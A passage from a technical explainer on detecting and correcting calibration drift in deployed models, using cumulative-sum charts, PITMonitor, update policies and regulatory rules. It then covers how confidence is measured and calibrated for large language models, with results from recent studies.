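The threshold was clearly better, but an error of 4 points would use up most of the 0.05 gap permitted for the X-ray network. With new subtypes, the estimate was too inaccurate to support any decision about calibration.

Later tests showed similar limits. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) covered 197 shifts in three image classification tasks, including skin photographs from seven other collections. The threshold method had an average error of 4.4 points, and fitting a separate threshold for each predicted class cut this to 3.5. When only the two rarest classes of one dataset appeared in use, the average error was 27.0 points with the ordinary methods and 21.7 with the class-specific ones. The estimates may also be too optimistic.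 *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based methods tended to underestimate the detectors' error rate.

Monitoring without labels has the same limit as recalibrating without them. Garg and colleagues prove that the same unlabelled data can fit different accuracies, depending on the kind of shift. Suppose a calibrated model gives half of its source cases a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, so 60% of cases are positive. In use, only 25% of cases get 0.9. Under covariate shift, the model is right on 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 70% = 75% of cases, which equals its average confidence. Under label shift, the same outputs imply that 20% of cases are positive and that the model is right on 85%, so it is underconfident by 0.10. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026),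 methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the probability of each label given the input stays the same, which rules out concept shift.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

A team that gets labels promptly can test calibration directly, but repeating an ordinary test produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a calibrated model, so a team that runs it on new cases every day for a year should expect about 18 of them. After investigating that many, staff may well ignore a real alarm.

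The team could run each daily test at the 0.014% level (5% divided by 365), which keeps the chance of a false alarm in that year below 5%. But each test would then need about 2.8 times as many labels to detect the same gap with 80% probability. Daily tests also discard earlier evidence, so they can miss a small gap that persists for months. Sequential monitors avoid this by adding up evidence from case to case.

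### A cumulative-sum chart

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt a chart that factories have long used to detect small, lasting changes. It works for models with two classes:

1. Choose a departure from calibration that matters, such as true odds that are half the predicted odds.
2. For each labelled case, calculate W, the logarithm of the outcome's probability under that departure divided by its probability according to the model.
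3. Update the running sum: new S = max(0, old S + W).
4. Raise an alarm if S exceeds a limit.

For X-rays that the model labels "not urgent" with probability 0.95, halving the odds lowers the probability to 0.905. A correct answer then gives W = log(0.905 / 0.95) = −0.05, and a mistake gives log(0.095 / 0.05) = +0.64, so about 13 correct answers cancel one mistake. If the model is calibrated, W averages −0.014 and S keeps returning to zero. If accuracy is only 0.905, W averages +0.017 and S tends to rise. Keeping S from falling below zero prevents a long good period from delaying a later alarm.

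The chart's alarm limit is set by simulation. At each step, the procedure draws thousands of possible outcomes from the model's probabilities, as if the model were calibrated, and calculates the sum each would produce. It sets the limit so that only a chosen share α of the simulated sums exceeds it, then carries the sums that stayed within the limit forward to the next step. With α = 0.005, the chart should raise a false alarm about every 200 steps for a calibrated model, and in simulations the average was between 205 and 234. When the true odds were twice the predicted ones, the chart took an average of 37 steps to raise an alarm with one case per step, and 20 with three.

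Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images as vehicles or animals. They left birds and planes out of training and recalibration, and set α to 0.00001, or about one false alarm in 100,000 steps. The chart raised no alarm over the first 3,500 images, which included no birds or planes. From step 3,501, half of the images showed birds or planes, and the chart signalled at step 3,533, after 33 images from this mix.

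This was one run with an abrupt change, and Franck and colleagues expect longer delays if new subtypes appear only occasionally. Detection also depends on the type of miscalibration a chart is set to detect. They ran four charts on the same images, one each for log odds shifted up, shifted down, stretched or shrunk, and only two detected the change. A team can run all four, but this can raise its false-alarm rate up to fourfold.

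### A monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms

The chart controls how often false alarms occur, so it will eventually raise one even for a calibrated model. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes PITMonitor, which instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It starts from the probability integral transform, U, the total probability the model gave to outcomes up to and including the one that occurred. If a model gives a 70% chance that a patient will stay in hospital at most four days, and the patient stays exactly four, U is 0.7. For a calibrated model, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

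1. After case t, find the rank R of its U among all t values so far, counting from the lowest.
2. Calculate p = (R − 1 + V) / t, where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the distribution of U has not changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B equal bins, each with a starting count of 1. Calculate e = B × (count in the bin that contains p) / (total count), then add p to its bin.
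4. Update the evidence, starting from M = 0: new M = e × (old M + 1 / (t(t + 1))).
5. Raise an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

The value e works like the payoff from a bet of 1 that p will fall where earlier values fell most often. With ten bins, a bin that holds 20% of the total count pays 2, and one that holds 5% pays 0.5. If nothing has changed, the average payoff is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The terms 1 / (t(t + 1)) divide a total stake of 1 among all the times at which a change could begin. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. In symbols, if the values of U are independent and keep the same distribution:

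P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

PITMonitor tests only for changes in calibration. A model that is equally overconfident from the first day onward has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm. An improvement in calibration can also trigger one. The team therefore needs a separate calibration test at the start and should restart the monitor after each recalibration. Opposite errors in two patient groups can also cancel out in the overall distribution of U, so important groups need their own monitors.

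Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 synthetic streams for a network that predicts a number. Each stream had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change and 189 for a gradual one, but 1,919 when the change spread slowly from one part of the data. ADWIN is an older detector that adapts the length of its comparison window. It did better on this benchmark, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases, but it has no guarantee for unlimited monitoring.

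PITMonitor can also miss a change that follows a long stable period, because the bins adapt slowly and the new values of U gradually become part of the comparison set. Restarting it regularly would help, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

The cumulative-sum chart suits the X-ray network better. The team knows that overconfidence above 0.95 is the harmful error, and it wants an alarm even if the network was overconfident from the start.

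### When the system changes its own labels

Both monitors can react to a change that the system itself caused. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients if untreated. Doctors treat everyone above 30%, and treatment halves the risk, so 200 patients develop sepsis instead of 400. A monitor then shows that the model overestimates risk by 20 percentage points. If the team recalibrates the model, the predicted risk for similar patients falls to 20%, doctors stop treating them, and their sepsis rate returns to 40%.

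The system can also affect which cases get a reliable label. A radiologist who sees that the network called an X-ray "not urgent" may read it less carefully and agree with a mistake. To avoid this, the team can have a radiologist audit a random sample of X-rays from both the routine queue and the prompt readings, labeling them without seeing the network's answer. The team then weights the sample as it did for recalibration. Auditing ten X-rays a day near the threshold would provide the 185 labels needed for a full test in under three weeks.

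No audit can show whether a treated patient would have developed sepsis without treatment. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and see whether they repay. A hospital could withhold alerts at random, but this is hard to justify unless doctors are unsure whether the alerts help. Without such a trial, the team should record who received treatment and avoid treating a fall in sepsis cases as proof that the model is overconfident.

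### Choosing a response

Franck and colleagues advise against recalibrating every time their chart signals, because the right response depends on the cause. Recalibrating can hide a broken data feed or a kind of object the network has never seen. The team should first check for software updates, missing inputs, new machines and changes in labelling, and use the fallback while it investigates.

| Finding | Response |
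|---|---|
| The gap is too small to affect decisions | Do nothing and keep monitoring |
| An input or software fault | Repair it and test again |
| The gap is too large, but ranking is as good as before | Recalibrate |
| Ranking has become worse, or new subtypes have appeared | Retrain, then check whether the new model needs recalibrating |

Guan and colleagues warn that a model retrained on new data can lose what it had learned about rare conditions, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The team should therefore test a retrained model on older cases as well as recent ones.

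Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared update policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, of which 20% defaulted. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and tested each policy on the nine years that followed. Retraining cost 5 units and recalibration 1. The triggered policy did nothing when the inputs had changed little. After a moderate change it recalibrated if ECE was high, and after a large change it retrained, adding recalibration if ECE or AUC was poor. Instability is the average yearly change in AUC plus that in ECE, ignoring direction:

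| Policy | Average AUC | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum favour the triggered policy because it was the most stable and cost 73% less than yearly retraining. For calibration alone, yearly recalibration looks better. It achieved a lower ECE than the triggered policy and almost the same ECE as yearly retraining, at a fifth of the cost of yearly retraining. Retraining was worthwhile mainly because it gave better ranking.

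Instability is also a questionable target, because a model with a constantly high ECE would score perfectly on it. A version of the triggered policy with one fewer recalibration had a lower average ECE (0.026) but counted as less stable. The reported cost of 12 is also unclear, because one retraining and two recalibrations should add up to 7. The remaining 5 may be for the initial training, which was not counted for the "never update" policy.

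The evidence is limited in other ways. The model used boosted decision trees, not a deep network, and the intervals for instability overlap. Rahman and Tabassum apparently chose the triggers using the same years they tested them on. They also assumed each year's outcomes were known by the end of the year, but defaults can take 6 or 12 months to appear, so a real lender would have to recalibrate on older loans.

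### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval in advance for planned updates. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, first appeared in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The plan is optional and the guidance is not binding. For the X-ray network, a plan could specify when to refit the temperature, how many local labels to use, and which tests the new version must pass.

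Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Act doesn't set a limit on calibration error, so the provider has to choose one. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

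These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

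## Language models and their stated confidence

The X-ray network performs a single task with two classes. A large language model, which writes text one piece at a time, may get a billing question, a legal question and a request for code within the same minute. Each new kind of request is a distribution shift, so such a model faces shift routinely.

A free-text answer also has no fixed list of classes, so the team has to define "correct" before it can measure calibration. For example, if an answer makes five independent factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, all five will be right only 77% of the time. A confidence of 0.95 is therefore calibrated if the team grades each claim separately, but too high by 0.18 if it grades whole answers.

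### Four ways to get a confidence

A classifier gives one obvious confidence, but a team can get at least four from a language model. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". The probability of that answer was 0.45, and the model could also have written "It is Canberra" (0.25), "Sydney" (0.20) or "It is Sydney" (0.10).

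Multiplying the token probabilities of that text gives a confidence of 0.45. This understates the probability the model assigns to the answer, because another 0.25 went to the same answer in different words. The product also shrinks as answers get longer, so many teams use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, although it is not the probability of any particular event. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.78.

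Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that token probabilities become almost useless as a measure of confidence if the model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is Canberra", the final answer only repeats it, so "Canberra" gets a probability near 1. A wrong answer such as "Sydney" would also get a probability near 1 if the reasoning had ended with it. Michael and colleagues also could not get usable token probabilities from two of the model families they tested.

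The team can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "95%". This works with any model that follows the instruction, and it adds only a few tokens. But the number is generated text, and it matches accuracy only if training has made it match. The wording of the request can also change the number.

To measure agreement, the team asks the same question ten times with some randomness in how the model picks tokens. If seven answers are Canberra, the confidence is 0.70. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times the computation and requires a rule for when two answers match. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) treats two free-text answers as the same if a separate network finds that each implies the other. Agreement fails as a measure of confidence when the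 model repeats a mistake. If it answered Sydney all ten times, its confidence in Sydney would be 1.00.

The remaining option is to train a small separate model to predict whether an answer is correct. Its input is either the question and answer or the language model's internal features for them. It learns from earlier answers how often similar ones are right, and might give this one a 0.80 probability of being correct. It needs training data, and it can fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

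The four confidences for one answer are therefore 0.45, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.80. The answer is right, but we would need many graded answers to tell which of the four measures is calibrated. Zollo and colleagues compared similar measures on nine reasoning models with at most 14 billion parameters and five sets of questions. Average ECE was 0.20 for token probabilities, 0.27 for stated numbers, 0.09 for agreement among 100 answers and 0.08 for their trained predictor. Agreement was best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.84, compared with about 0.70 for the trained predictor and less for the other two.

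### How later training can damage calibration

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of text by minimizing cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that even pretrained models with at most a billion parameters are well calibrated when confidence is measured as the share of repeated answers to the same question that have the same meaning.

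Developers then train the model further, to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct. A reward for correct answers is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose everything the model has learned supports a 70% chance that the answer is Canberra and a 30% chance that it is Sydney. If the model answers Canberra with probability q, its expected reward is:

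0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

Suppose a model answers many two-answer questions where the likelier answer is correct 70% of the time. Its accuracy is highest when q, the probability that it gives the likelier answer, is 1. Training would raise q from 0.7 to 1 and accuracy from 58% to 70%. But token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers would both rise to 1, leaving the model overconfident by 0.30.

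*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and one trained further with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The first two, both trained with proper scoring rules, were better calibrated than the third. But training a model to imitate example answers can also harm calibration. When Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions with ordinary cross-entropy in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, calibration was best early in training and then got worse, while accuracy barely improved.

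Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also worsen the calibration of its stated confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on maths problems. Its accuracy rose both on similar problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions outside the training data. However, the ECE of its stated confidence also rose, from 0.137 to 0.162 on the similar problems and from 0.248 to 0.400 on GPQA.

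The way developers score models also encourages overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format also contributes. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

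The best-known early case is GPT-4, whose ECE got worse after instruction training, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report. But post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training, and the post-trained versions had lower ECE and ranked their answers better, at every size and with three ways of measuring confidence. Different training recipes or confidence measures could explain the conflict, so a team can't infer a model's calibration from the fact that it was post-trained.

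### What tests of recent models found

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before testing 11 models on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and six were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Five sets covered general knowledge, science, logic puzzles from a law-school test, reading comprehension, and judging whether an answer was made up. In the sixth set, LifeEval, the model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true probability.

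The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Models tended to be overconfident on the logic puzzles, where accuracy averaged 59%, while all but the smallest model were underconfident on the science and reading questions. The logic result is based on 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the team kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format.

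LifeEval shows the effect of difficulty most clearly because the kind of question stays the same. When guesses had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. When guesses had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points while accuracy rose by 82, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A team that checked only the easy questions might raise all confidences by 11 points, which would increase overconfidence on the hardest questions from 25 points to 36.

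Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150, although their guesses were only slightly more accurate. The chat group contained older and smaller models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gap was similar between DeepSeek's reasoning model, which had an ECE of 0.031, and its chat model, which had 0.124.

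*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them nearly unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was among the newest.

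Larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning effort but 0.141 at low effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues read this as better calibration. Some of the improvement may come from higher accuracy, because the Brier score rewards both. A person who took the test got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right and scored 0.103. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the person would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The person's actual score was about half that baseline, while Gemini's was only 28% lower.

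The same two leading models look very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale AI, which runs its leaderboard, calculates calibration error from stated confidence by squaring the gaps, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. An online copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists figures credited to Scale AI in February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
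|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. An error of 46 points on questions it mostly got wrong almost certainly means overconfidence. These figures are second-hand, and some of the error may come from mistakes in the answer key. The same article cites an investigation suggesting that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, right answers are marked as mistakes and a model looks overconfident, but that probably explains only part of gaps this large.

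### Whether calibration carries over to new tasks

Zollo and colleagues tested their predictor on tasks it had not learned from. It learns without labels, from whether two answers to the same question agree, and a step function fitted on further pairs then recalibrates its output. They also tried fitting the step function directly to token probabilities. ECE in each case was:

| Confidence | Maths in new languages | A different maths set | A different general-knowledge or science set |
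|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated number | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probabilities with a fitted map | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Trained predictor | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Under language shift, the predictor's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Its advantage almost disappeared on the different maths set. The map fitted to token probabilities cut average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 on matching data, but on the different maths set it did worse than no map. No method was well calibrated on the different general-knowledge and science sets, even with 100 answers per question.

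A temperature fitted on the wrong task can also do harm. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions and compared temperatures with their own method, CALM. During fine-tuning, CALM adjusts the scale and offset of each token's raw score to spread out the model's predictions on held-out inputs, while the weights continue to fit the training answers. The table gives ECE:

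| Model | No correction | Temperature from another task | CALM, trained on another task | Temperature from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

CALM transferred better than temperature scaling for three of the four models, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 60% to 52%. A single number fitted on labelled questions from the target task had the lowest ECE in every comparison.

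CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first number is the share of the model's sampled answers to that question that are correct. The target for the second is 1 if the answer it gave is correct and 0 if not. The reward for each number is 1 minus its squared distance from the target, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true estimate. After training on maths, the 30-billion-parameter model's second number had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022 on similar problems, 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA.

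On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the CALIBER model was right only 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.399, while a simplified version of a rival method had a slightly better 0.374. CALIBER's Brier score was 0.214, but always stating 5% confidence would have given a much better score of about 0.05. After training on maths, the model was evidently still overconfident about obscure facts.

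The teams that designed these methods reported nearly all of these gains. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also tests its own method, and reports that training a model to state its confidence cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. Finlay and colleagues rebuilt the competing methods in simplified forms, which made the comparison more controlled but may have weakened them. Independent tests are therefore important, as they were for energy-based calibration of image classifiers.

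### Calibrating a deployed language model

The evidence favours calibrating each task separately on its own labelled examples. Suppose a company's assistant answers billing and warranty questions and states a confidence of 0.95 for every answer. It is right on 94% of billing questions and 80% of warranty questions. If billing makes up 90% of the labelled sample, overall accuracy is 92.6%, and the assistant looks almost calibrated. The team would find the gap of 0.15 on warranty questions only by measuring them separately.

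The team should first write down what counts as a correct answer and check any automatic grader against human grades. It can then compare the available confidence measures, choose one that ranks correct answers above wrong ones well, and fit a temperature or another simple map. If the model states its confidence as a number, the team should cap a stated 100% at, say, 99% before fitting, because 100% has infinite log odds, which no temperature can reduce.

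A calibration map fitted on another task may not work on the new one, so the team needs to test it there before relying on it. Even a few labels from the new task help. In the earlier study of language-model judges, temperatures fitted on 16 such labels seldom did harm. Before any labels exist, agreement among the model's repeated answers is the best-supported signal for choosing which answers to send to a person. That evidence comes from fairly small models and short answers, and agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

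The team also needs to repeat the check after any change to the model version, the prompt or the decoding settings, which control how the system picks tokens. Agreement depends on the decoding settings. With no randomness, the model gives the same answer every time, so agreement is always 1. Such changes can also cause prediction sets to lose coverage. If the labels record the right answer to each question, rather than only whether the old version got it right, the team can grade a new version on the same questions without asking experts again.

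### Whether stronger models will make this unnecessary

There is evidence that calibration improves with capability. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time in a group it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The LifeEval results for reasoning models also support this, as do the ConfidenceBench results for larger models, though less clearly.

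However, people also give stronger models harder work. If confidence keeps falling less than accuracy as tasks get harder, overconfidence will reappear wherever a model is near the limit of its ability, as it seems to on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models can also be worse, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is, and many companies choose small models because they are cheaper. The tests cover models from early 2026 and before, so later models may adjust their confidence to difficulty better.

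The objection does hold for tasks that a model has clearly mastered. If an error is 10 times as bad as a review, as assumed earlier, a team can accept every answer without looking at its confidence when accuracy is above 90% for every kind of question the system gets. To check this, the team would need labelled examples of each kind, the same data it would use for calibration.
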